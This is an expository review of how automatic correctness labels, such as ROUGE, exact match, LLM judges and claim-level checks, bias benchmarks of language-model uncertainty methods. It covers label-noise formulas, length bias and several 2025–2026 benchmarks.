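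The accuracy figures may explain why Mistral was more affected. On NQ-Open, the judge accepted 39.0% of its answers and ROUGE only 7.8%, so ROUGE rejected at least four in five answers the judge considered correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, ROUGE accepted 20.9% and the judge 35.8%. In another experiment, the researchers lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences. Four repetitions raised the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

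Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length still predicted errors when the judge provided the labels. With the five examples in the prompt, the mean length of Mistral's samples had an AUROC of 0.713, behind semantic entropy at 0.732 but ahead of the other five published methods. Any new method should therefore have to beat a length baseline.

Refusals complicate that result, because the judge's labels count them as errors. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions with the five examples, so a method can score better by recognizing refusals, which a user could see without it. Agnimo and colleagues instead removed refusals from their short-answer dataset before computing any metric. The result also warrants caution because none of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, though several are close. The researchers may have reversed scores that pointed the wrong way, which someone using a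 method without labels could not do.

To check the labels, three people graded each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open. Chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE. Both caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE flagged as wrong were wrong, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The researchers deliberately picked cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't represent performance on ordinary answers. On the full datasets, raw ROUGE scores separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than BERTScore, BLEU and two trained metrics, SummaC and UniEval. Much of ROUGE's error may therefore come from applying one cutoff to answers of very different lengths.

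### How accurate judges are

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, provide a broader comparison on answers to NQ and TriviaQA questions, mostly from chat systems. Two people looked up the facts for 400 answers without seeing the references, and a third resolved disagreements. In the table, lenient error is the average score of wrong answers and strict error is the average shortfall from 1 on correct answers:

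| Correctness function | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS (a trained classifier) | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| Judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |

The judges have the best balance, but even they reject a sixth to a fifth of correct answers. Exact match does very badly, probably because chat systems answer in sentences.

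Exact match does very well when the answers come from a fixed list. Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose diagnoses or hospital outcomes from given options, and two reviewers graded 450 of the answers. Exact match rejected 4 of the 229 correct answers and accepted none of the 221 wrong ones. A judge accepted all the correct answers but also 16 wrong ones, all of them among the sample's 30 invalid or noncommittal answers. This type of mistake is serious in a benchmark of uncertainty methods because it would penalize a method for giving noncommittal answers high uncertainty.

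Other checks from 2026 mostly find that judges agree with people on about nine answers in ten, but the mistakes go in both directions:

- In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, the judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%.
- In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the judge was right on 278 of 300 answers. It wrongly rejected 15 and wrongly accepted 7.
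- In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge agreed with two reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of grading decisions, and its mistakes were mostly lenient. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%.
- In *ListQA* (2026), where answers are lists, the judge matched human verdicts on 92.8% of list items. Its chance-corrected agreement was 0.793, only modestly better than the 0.735 of ROUGE with a cutoff.

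Goloburda and colleagues report 98% to 100% agreement for the judge in their uncertainty benchmark. They wrote separate grading prompts for questions with one answer, questions with several answers and ambiguous questions, which probably helped. But only one person checked the labels, using the same guidelines as the judge, so the result doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed.

### Where judges go wrong

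Some of the judge's mistakes come from its instructions. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* sometimes rejected accurate answers for not being specific enough, while people accepted them. A prompt can say how to grade such answers, but two benchmarks may reasonably choose different rules. Offering a verdict such as "cannot judge" causes a different problem if the benchmark drops the answers that receive it. In tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct.

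Judges also vary slightly between runs. Feng and colleagues ran each judge twice on 998 answers, and the two scores differed by 0.016 to 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the prompt or the judge model adds more variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that using a single judge can give a method's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, and that using four different judges roughly halves that deviation.

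Judges are much less reliable without a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that their ratings then change from run to run and cluster near the top of the scale. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect answers) was 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor source material. Part of the improvement comes from the judge being able to match the answer to the reference, since a correct answer repeats it. On summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, a reference alone didn't help.

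Reference answers can be incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers their source dataset marked wrong were factually correct. They identified 26 such answers during development. Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against a note drawn from Wikipedia. Its strict error was 0.082, about half that of the best ordinary judge, and its lenient error was 0.073. However, FactForm costs about four times as much per answer, and an ordinary judge did better on answers that the dataset marked correct.

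A judge may instead ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference provided. Half of the replies matched the new reference and half matched the old one, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 50% of the time. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges did worst on replies that matched the false reference, often marking them wrong. The drop in accuracy nearly disappeared when the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question.

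Larger judges weren't consistently better at following the reference, but a version of Qwen 3 30B trained to reason fell only to 85.2% on the science questions, while the standard version fell to 49.3%. Newer judges may therefore fix one fault but introduce another, because they follow the reference more faithfully even when it is wrong. Overruling a bad reference can produce a more accurate label, but a judge that does so only on subjects it knows well applies different standards to different questions.

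If a judge comes from the same family as the tested model, both may have learned the same errors from training, and the judge may then accept the model's most confident mistakes. Agnimo and colleagues, for instance, used Llama 3.1 70B to grade answers from two Llama 2 models and Mistral. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant tendency for judges to favor their own answers when they had reference answers, so the risk is probably greatest when judges have no references.

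A panel of judges from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because averaging their verdicts removes random variation but not the mistakes they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judging health questions repeated another judge's errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The median verdict of the three did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the study's datasets, although the researchers identified that judge with hindsight.

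### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography of several paragraphs may contain thirty true statements and two false ones, so marking the whole biography correct or incorrect loses most of the information. For their long-answer dataset, Agnimo and colleagues had a language model split each answer into atomic claims, short statements that can be true or false on their own. The judge then checked each claim against passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

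The claim verdicts become one score through F1@K. If S of an answer's N claims have support, then

P = S/N, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of claims with support, and R measures whether the answer provides enough of them, with K as the quota. Without R, a model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim. Agnimo and colleagues set K to 32 and, for AUROC, counted any answer with a score below 0.5 as an error. For RAGTruth, they counted an answer as an error if it contained even one unsupported passage. Applied to three invented answers, the two rules disagree every time:

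| Claims | Supported | F1@32 | Label with a cutoff of 0.5 | Label if one unsupported claim is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.69 | correct | wrong |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | wrong | correct |
| 60 | 32 | 0.70 | correct | wrong |

With K = 32 and a cutoff of 0.5, an answer with fewer than 11 claims always counts as an error, even if every claim is true. This rule could benefit uncertainty methods that assign low uncertainty to long answers, whereas ROUGE labels favor methods that assign high uncertainty to them. PRR can use F1@32 without a cutoff, but F1@32 still penalizes short answers.

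The claim verdicts can be wrong for several reasons. Splitting an answer into claims can remove context, so that a claim such as "he won it again in 1936" no longer identifies the person or the prize. A true claim can also look unsupported because the search missed the relevant passage or Wikipedia does not cover the subject.

### Exact checks

For some tasks, a program can verify an answer without comparing it to a reference text. For code, the program runs the model's solution on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct results. For constrained writing, such as a sentence of exactly ten words that ends in "rain", it counts the words and checks the last one. These checks give the same label every time and don't require a cutoff.

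A judge that compares replies with a reference can fail badly on open-ended tasks, because two valid answers may have nothing in common. If the task is to write a ten-word sentence, the reference could describe a farmer and the reply a football match. A judge prompted to check whether the two mean the same thing would reject the valid reply.

Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods on COLLIE, a set of constrained writing tasks, using exact labels and then labels from word-overlap metrics and language model judges. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking that correlated with the one from exact labels.

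For code, they recommend BigCodeBench, which uses unit tests to check practical Python programs. A faulty program can still pass if no test triggers the fault. Math problems with numerical answers can be graded by comparing numbers, but the grading program first has to find the final answer in the model's text, and a formatting mistake can make a correct solution look wrong.

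## How labelling errors change which method wins

Answer 3 is the method's worst mistake among the ten answers because it is wrong at a confidence of 0.85. Suppose its reference answer was out of date and answer 3 was correct. Correcting the label gives seven correct answers and three wrong ones, with 20 of the 21 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.95 even though the uncertainty scores haven't changed. If the faulty reference had belonged to answer 10 instead, correcting it would have lowered the AUROC to 0.62 with the same scores.

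A single label matters much less among thousands of answers, but labelling errors can still change which method wins if they are related to the uncertainty scores. They can even put a useless method first. Errors unrelated to the scores make useful methods look worse but leave their expected order unchanged.

### Random errors

Ielanskyi and colleagues work out the case in which every label has the same probability p of being flipped, whatever the answer. A method with a true AUROC of A then has an expected AUROC of

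A(1 − 2p) + p

With p = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. With p = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, and every method gets 0.5.

This formula assumes equally many correct and wrong answers. The general version needs two numbers. Let a be the share of answers labeled correct that are really wrong, and b the share of answers labeled wrong that are really correct. The pairs that AUROC compares then come in four kinds:

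| Answer labeled correct | Answer labeled wrong | Share of pairs | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| really correct | really wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| really wrong | really wrong | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| really correct | really correct | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| really wrong | really correct | ab | 1 − A |

"The right order" here means that the answer labeled wrong has the higher uncertainty. If both answers are really correct, or both really wrong, a score unrelated to the labeling errors is equally likely to put either one first. Santilli and colleagues derive the sum over the four rows, which simplifies to

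0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

When half the answers are correct, a and b both equal p, and the formula reduces to the first one. If the model is right 90% of the time, flipping 10% of the labels lowers AUROC more, because half of the answers labeled wrong are then correct. This makes b equal to 0.5 and reduces an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.65.

Real judges make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. The yes-or-no judge tested by Feng and colleagues accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of correct ones. If these mistakes were unrelated to uncertainty, the judge would have the following effect on a method with a true AUROC of 0.80:

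| Model's true accuracy | a | b | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the last row, about two thirds of the model's apparent errors are the judge's mistakes. The same judge therefore becomes worse for testing uncertainty methods as the models it grades get better.

Very low accuracy causes the same problem in reverse. In the short-answer dataset of Agnimo and colleagues, the judge labeled 1,637 of Llama 2 7B's answers wrong and only 130 correct. If 39 of those 130 were actually wrong, only 2% of all labels would be incorrect, but 30% of the "correct" labels would be (a = 0.3), and an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.71.

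For a fixed set of labels, a and b are the same for every method. Random errors therefore preserve the expected order of the methods as long as a + b is less than 1, but they shrink the gaps between methods. With the labels in the last row of the table, a true difference of 0.03 between two methods becomes 0.01, which sampling noise can easily hide.

### Errors that depend on answer length

Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length says nothing about correctness here, so a score that treats long answers as more uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the correctness function rejects all 25 long correct answers and makes no other mistakes. It accepts 25 answers, all short, and rejects 75, of which 50 are long. The table compares this with 25 mistaken rejections that fall on correct answers at random:

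| Uncertainty score | True labels | 25 random rejections | 25 long answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Real method, unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reversed length (short = uncertain) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Both sets of labels contain the same number of errors. The real uncertainty method still wins clearly when the errors are random, but it loses to a simple word count when they are not.

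Santilli and colleagues use the term "mutual bias" for cases where the uncertainty score and the errors of the correctness function depend on the same feature of the answer. A method's measured AUROC is too high if it tends to give high uncertainty to correct answers that the function rejects, and too low if it tends to give them low uncertainty. More data does not help, because the distortion is the same in every sample.

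ROUGE-L and sequence probability both penalize long answers. When ROUGE-L is used to label which answers are correct, this shared bias makes sequence probability look better at detecting errors than it is.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also give a formula for errors tied to particular answers, but it still counts every pair with one incorrect label as half right. That assumption fails in the cases where mutual bias matters. For the relabeled answer 3, the formula gives 0.88 instead of the actual 0.95, because it assumes that half of that answer's pairs are in the right order. All of them are, since answer 3 has a higher confidence than all three answers still labeled wrong.

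Uncertainty scores and correctness labels can both depend on features other than length, though length is the easiest to detect. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words may make a model less certain and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. If the same language model produces both the uncertainty score and the correctness verdict, the same factual errors may affect both. Stated confidence and a judge's verdicts may both depend on writing style. Trained probes learn from correctness labels, so if one function labels both the training answers and the test answers, a probe can learn to predict that function's mistakes.

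### How far real rankings move

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) and four question-answering datasets. They repeated the evaluation with seven correctness functions, keeping everything else fixed. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, so even a correct answer was usually much longer than the reference answer.

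The ranking of the methods changed with the labelling function, and sequence probability, perplexity and the probes moved most. Two baselines that only counted tokens or characters were competitive with the real methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from a judge or from AlignScore. Several of the real methods' scores also had significant rank correlations with length, some positive and some negative. The researchers suspect that this inflated the rank of sequence probability in the original LM-Polygraph paper, which used ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

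Four people graded each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B as a check on the automatic labels. A prompted judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a cutoff of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains all the reference's words in order. Extra words can't lower an answer's recall, but a model could exploit this by listing several guesses. These three labelling functions also ranked the uncertainty methods fairly similarly. Labels from ordinary ROUGE-L and SentenceBERT depended heavily on the cutoff, and at some cutoffs they agreed with the human labels no better than chance.

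The graders were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. Their labels can therefore reveal when a scoring function marks an answer incorrectly against the reference, but not when the reference itself is wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found a similar divide. On CoQA and SQuAD, the methods ranked in one order when judges labelled the answers and in another order under most ROUGE variants. The word-overlap metrics disagreed with each other partly because of their software. Many studies use implementations that give a BLEU score of 0 if either text has fewer than four words, and a ROUGE-2 score of 0 if either has fewer than two. Even a perfect answer therefore scores 0 on BLEU when the reference is only one or two words long. AlignScore gave a ranking that matched neither group, although it had agreed well with people in the other study. The researchers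 used its default settings and think that adjusting them might help.

They then measured how much a method could gain from a favorable choice of function. For each of 14 methods, they counted how often it ranked in the top three, once with the average over many judges and once with whichever function and cutoff suited it best:

| Method | Average over judges | Most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
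| Minimum token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

Minimum token log-probability uses only the least probable token in the answer, and TokenSAR weights each token by how much removing it changes the meaning. A method ranked at random would reach the top three in 21.4% of cases. Minimum token log-probability gets there less often than that when the judges label the answers, but more than twice as often as that with the labels most favourable to it. Picking the best of many noisy results inevitably produces some gain, but a researcher who tried several labelling functions and reported one would benefit from the same noise.

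Neither study ranked the methods by human labels. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, did so for seven methods. They used answers from four small Llama and Qwen models to 100 TriviaQA questions and to 200 AmbigQA questions, half of them ambiguous. They treated the AUROC computed with human labels as the truth, then replaced those labels with ones from many automatic labelling functions. They sorted the functions by F1 against the human labels, calling those above 0.7 good and those below 0.3 poor. On TriviaQA answers from the larger Llama model, exact match was poor and two judges were good.

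There were twelve combinations of model and question set. Grouping them by the method that was truly best shows a clear pattern in the average rank, from 1 to 7, that this method received:

| Truly best method | Combinations | Good functions | Medium functions | Poor functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, with or without length normalization | 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stated confidence, P(True) or semantic confidence | 9 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

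With poor labelling functions, the best method ranked below the middle unless it was based on sequence probability. Random errors would not favour one family of methods in this way. Sequence-probability methods probably benefit because strict word matching accepts short answers in the expected wording, and such answers also tend to have high token probabilities. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, poor functions gave the best method an average rank of 6.3 and the worst one 1.3.

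Ilia and Aziz stress that labeling errors harm the most informative methods most. This is partly arithmetic, because random errors remove the same proportion of every method's lead over 0.5, so the best method loses the most points, and a method in first place can only move down. The top method may also have ranked first partly by luck, since each combination had only 100 questions. But luck can't explain much of the fall, because the best method stayed near the top with good labeling functions.

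### Why changing the judge can matter so little

Agnimo and colleagues found more stable rankings of methods. They relabeled three of their four datasets with Qwen2.5-72B instead of Llama 3.1 70B, keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed. In all nine combinations of dataset and model, the old and new rankings by AUROC had a rank correlation between 0.906 and 0.995.

Although the rankings were stable, the two judges' labels agreed on only 71.86% of Mistral's long answers. The paper attributes the stable rankings to the judges putting the answers in a similar order of quality. That fits the two Llama 2 models, where the rank correlations between the judges' quality scores were 0.94 and 0.93, but the correlation for Mistral was only 0.43.

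Random errors could also explain the disagreement. Suppose two judges independently mislabel answers at random, one 10% of the time and the other 22.5%. They disagree on 28% of answers, as often as the real judges did on Mistral's answers. If half the answers are correct, three methods with true AUROCs of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 score 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58 with the first judge's labels and 0.67, 0.61 and 0.56 with the second's. Both sets of labels rank the methods in the correct order.

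The finding is also compatible with that of Santilli and colleagues because the two studies made different changes. Replacing ROUGE with a judge removes a strong dependence on length, whereas swapping one large judge for another, with the same references and similar instructions, probably leaves most shared biases in place. If both judges favor a certain writing style, the ranking will be stable but wrong. Agnimo and colleagues acknowledge that the swap measures sensitivity, not the correctness of the labels, and that nobody had checked this version of the Qwen judge against human judgments.

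The winning method can also change even when the rank correlation is high. Among about 46 methods, a correlation of 0.906 corresponds to a typical shift of almost six places. The comparison includes many methods that do badly whichever judge grades the answers, and these raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between the best methods. On Mistral's short answers, several agreement methods had AUROCs of 0.80 or 0.81, so a small change in the labels could reorder them. Studies of seven or eight popular methods include fewer clearly weak methods to stabilize the ranking.

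### Remedies

A judge is the best default for short answers to factual questions, because it did best in the human checks and removes most of the dependence on length. Few researchers verify that it works on their own data. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those checked them against human labels. They also found that a function's overall agreement with people was only a rough predictor of its effect on the ranking.

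The judge's rate of agreement with people reflects how many labelling errors it makes, but not which answers they fall on. A sample of answers graded by people can also show this. Among the answers that people consider correct, the test compares the uncertainty scores of those the judge accepted with those it rejected. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to a method's scores, the AUROC between the two groups should be close to 0.5. A value of 0.7 would mean that the method gets credit for predicting the judge's mistakes. The same test works on the answers that people consider wrong. A good judge makes few mistakes, so a few hundred graded answers may not include enough of them for the comparison.

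Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model or prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 0.04 with a single judge, which corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The halving follows directly from averaging, because the researchers simulated panels by drawing at random from 14 existing sets of verdicts. The standard deviation measures only how much judges differ from one another, not the errors they share. It also overstates the uncertainty about which method is better, since a less accurate judge lowers the AUROC of most methods together. The extra verdicts cost only about $40 for the whole study.

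Ielanskyi and colleagues compute a separate AUROC for each judge and average the results, which reduces the variation but does not correct the bias toward 0.5. Taking a majority vote of the judges on each answer before computing AUROC can reduce the labelling errors themselves. If three judges each mislabel 10% of answers independently, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and an AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.78 instead of 0.74. Real judges share many mistakes, so the actual benefit is smaller.

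Disagreement between judges also helps to find bad questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. For a question about small wild cats, the reference answer was "(Wild) at", with the "c" missing from "cat". For one about a Canadian-born actor, the accepted answers were variant names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asked who became Canada's prime minister in November "last year" without giving the year. Dropping such questions removes errors that no judge could fix, but dropping every disputed answer would also make the benchmark easier.

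Exact checks, such as unit tests for code, remove the need for a judge. They are the strongest remedy where they apply, but a method that detects faulty programs may not detect false statements about history. Correct answers can also be scarce. The models tested by Ielanskyi and colleagues solved between 7% and 35% of the BigCodeBench tasks. With so few correct programs, even a small number of faulty ones that pass the tests would be a large share of the programs labeled correct.

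The remaining option is to change the uncertainty score instead of the labels. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts a method's score u from the number of tokens n, and keep only the difference:

corrected score = u − (αn + β)

An answer then counts as uncertain only if its score is high for its length. In the example with 50 long answers, a score that depends only on length would become constant and get an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the labels are.

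The correction also matters for methods that already divide by length. In translations by Llama 3.1 8B, sequence probability assigned higher uncertainty to longer outputs, while perplexity and mean token entropy assigned them slightly lower uncertainty. With translation quality scored by COMET, the correction raised average PRR on translation by 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy. It did not improve a method based on word overlap between samples, which is expected because that method depends only weakly on length.

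Removing the effect of length entirely is a mistake when longer answers really are worse. On GSM8K's math problems, longer solutions were less often correct, presumably because harder problems need more steps. Vashurin and colleagues therefore fit another line that predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality from the corrected score. This raised perplexity's PRR on GSM8K by 0.09 but did not improve sequence probability, probably because sequence probability already favoured short answers. This version needs quality labels, which gives it an advantage over methods that use none. The labels can also bring back the original bias. If they come from ROUGE, the line will predict low quality for long answers, and subtracting that prediction will bias the corrected score against them.

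The researchers skip this step for translation because they consider quality independent of length. Their regressions support that only loosely, since 45 of the 72 trends they report are significant at the 5% level. The trends are mostly small compared with the trend in sequence probability, but many are about as steep as the trend in perplexity, so it is less clear that perplexity's length trend is purely a bias.

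Comparing methods within groups of answers of similar length controls for length without fitting a line. Agnimo and colleagues did this on RAGTruth, whose labels come from people, so an automatic labelling function could not have created the link between labels and length. Of Llama 2 13B's shortest answers, 27% contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% of its longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on this model's answers, the best of any score. When answers were split into five length groups, however, its average AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57, depending on the model. Sequence probability had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group of Mistral's answers but was near or below chance on both Llama models. Length is a reasonable way to flag risky answers here, but researchers should use the results within groups to judge whether a method detects anything else.

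## Benchmarks for long answers, grading, medicine and tool calls

Most benchmarks of uncertainty methods use questions whose answers are a few words long. A longer answer can be partly right, so its correctness is a matter of degree. If a text of twenty statements gets a single score, the reader also can't tell which statements to doubt. Answers can vary in length from one line to thousands of tokens, so the product of their token probabilities can shrink almost to 0.

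Some language model outputs are long answers, and others are short but must follow a fixed format, such as a grade or a command to another program. Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover both kinds, and their results differ on which methods work best.

### Long scientific answers

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on science and math questions because earlier comparisons, including those with LM-Polygraph, had focused on ranking.

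The first experiment used multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single letter. The model's confidence was the probability it gave that letter. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, spread their probability over several letters more often than instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. Most instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, so most of their answers landed in the highest confidence bin. Some Mistral models were exceptions.

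Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also concentrated their probability on one answer letter, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models kept more probability on the alternatives and were better calibrated. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in the developers' training processes are the cause. Calibration was worse on questions that require calculation or several steps than on questions that mainly require recall.

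The choice of prompt weakens the comparison with base models. All models received the prompt that gave the letters A to D the highest average probability across model types. With this prompt, instruction-tuned models assigned 99% of their probability to these letters, but base models assigned only 24%. A different prompt would have raised the base models' share to 59%. The experiment then forced every model to pick a letter, so the base models' confidences come from a task they were only partly following.

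In the second experiment, 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models worked through 250 questions from each of eight question sets, writing out their reasoning. With ten samples per prompt, this produced 685,000 responses. Only methods with scores between 0 and 1 qualified:

- Answer frequency, the share of the ten samples that give the same answer, was well calibrated on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions.
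- Stated confidence consisted mostly of a few high values. In instruction-tuned models it had no meaningful relation to correctness, though gpt-oss did better on the hardest questions.
- P(True) was close to 1 for most answers from several models and did not track correctness either.
- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) fell close to 0 on long answers. For each token, CCP uses a language-inference model to find which likely alternatives keep the meaning and which contradict it. The token's confidence is the share of this probability that keeps the meaning, and CCP multiplies these confidences over the whole answer.

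CCP's collapse is mainly an effect of length. Averaging over tokens would have prevented it, but the study did not test this.

Concentrating probability on one letter also makes ECE misleading, because confidence is then nearly constant and ECE depends mostly on the model's accuracy. In a real example from Müller and colleagues, confidence rises with accuracy in one reliability diagram and has no clear relation to it in another, yet the second has the lower ECE. They recommend reporting ECE only alongside a reliability diagram and other metrics.

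The benchmark tests long reasoning more than long answers, because its labels depend only on the final choice or number. This is its weakest point, since a response with faulty reasoning and a lucky result counts as correct. Labeling only the final answer also helps answer frequency, because a program can easily tell whether two samples chose the same option. In multiple-choice questions, the models judged each of the four options separately, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would be right 75% of the time.

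### Claims within an answer

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a separate score for each claim. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered factual questions in English, French, Spanish and German. The final dataset has 4,873 answers containing 20,751 claims. About 60% of the answers contain at least one false claim, and on average half of the claims in those answers are false, so rejecting those answers entirely would discard a lot of correct text.

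The dataset includes 24 logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) for every token. Researchers can use them to test a new token-probability method without running the models again.

Dentan and colleagues want methods that can check text as a model writes it, so they treat speed as a requirement. Splitting an answer into claims with a language model takes at least as much computation as writing the answer. Their program instead starts a new claim at punctuation marks and common words such as "the" or "of". This takes 0.2% of the generation time, but the pieces average about five tokens and often make no sense alone. The adapted version of CCP needed eight tokens of context on either side of each token.

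| Method | Added time, as a share of generation time | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 124% | 0.772 |
| SAR (weights tokens by their effect on the meaning) | 22% | 0.746 |
| Token entropy | 0.5% | 0.737 |
| Token probability | 0.5% | 0.732 |

CCP ranks first on this benchmark despite failing on long scientific answers. Each product here covers only a few tokens, and AUROC doesn't penalize values for being too low as long as their order is right. But CCP more than doubles the computing time for a gain of 0.035 over token entropy.

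None of the methods is accurate enough for reliable monitoring. At a threshold that flags 10% of the true claims, the best method catches 48% of the false ones. Roughly 30% of the claims are false, so about a third of its warnings would be false alarms. If 80% of the warnings must be correct, that method catches only 23.5% of the false claims.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labeled the claims using passages from a relevant Wikipedia page, and the dataset includes only answers for which both models agreed on every claim. Two people checked 200 of these answers. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 and 0.85 with the automatic labels and 0.92 with each other.

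This filter is the benchmark's weakest point. An answer with many claims gives the two judges more chances to disagree, so the filter mostly removes long answers. The discarded answers contained about 8.5 claims each, compared with 4.3 in those that remained. (The paper gives 5.3 for the discarded answers, but that is the average before filtering.) The answers were short to begin with, at 24.5 tokens on average, so the results may not carry over to texts of several paragraphs.

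### Grades for student work

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks uncertainty methods on the grades that models give to students' answers. Fourteen models graded answers to 14 questions, ranging from essays to chemistry problems, on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. They graded each answer five times with each of three prompts: one asking only for a grade, one asking for reasoning as well, and one that added graded examples. Human graders supplied the correct grades.

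Grades have an order, so giving a 0 instead of a 3 is a worse mistake than giving a 2, but AUROC treats both errors the same. Li and colleagues therefore also report the C-index, the share of pairs in which the answer with the larger grading error has the higher uncertainty. They also use a rejection curve based on the average size of the error. That curve counts a two-point error as twice as bad as a one-point error, although they argue that the distances between grades are not comparable.

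The benchmark compares 14 uncertainty methods, four based only on the grades and ten that measure how similar the full responses are. The table gives the average rank of six of them, where 1 is best and 14 is worst:

| Method | AUROC | C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the five grades | 4.71 | 5.44 |
| Share of grades that differ from the most common one | 4.82 | 5.50 |
| Average word overlap between responses | 6.97 | 6.69 |
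| Average entailment between responses | 7.66 | 7.74 |
| Average embedding similarity between responses | 8.32 | 8.15 |
| Semantic entropy of the responses | 9.95 | 9.70 |

Entropy of the grades does best overall, but its lead over word overlap shrinks from 2.3 places to 1.3 when the size of the error counts. One likely reason is that entropy ignores the order of the grades. The grades 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 have the same entropy as 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, even though the second set shows much more serious disagreement.

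The ranking of methods can reverse when the grader is a strong model. On two public datasets, the grade-based methods did better with StableLM 2 1.6B, the least accurate of the 14 models, while methods that compare responses did better with Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate. Li and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's more coherent explanations. Tied scores may also contribute, because five samples on a four-grade scale allow only six different entropy values, and a strong grader will often give the same grade all five times. The average over all 14 models could therefore mislead someone who uses a strong one.

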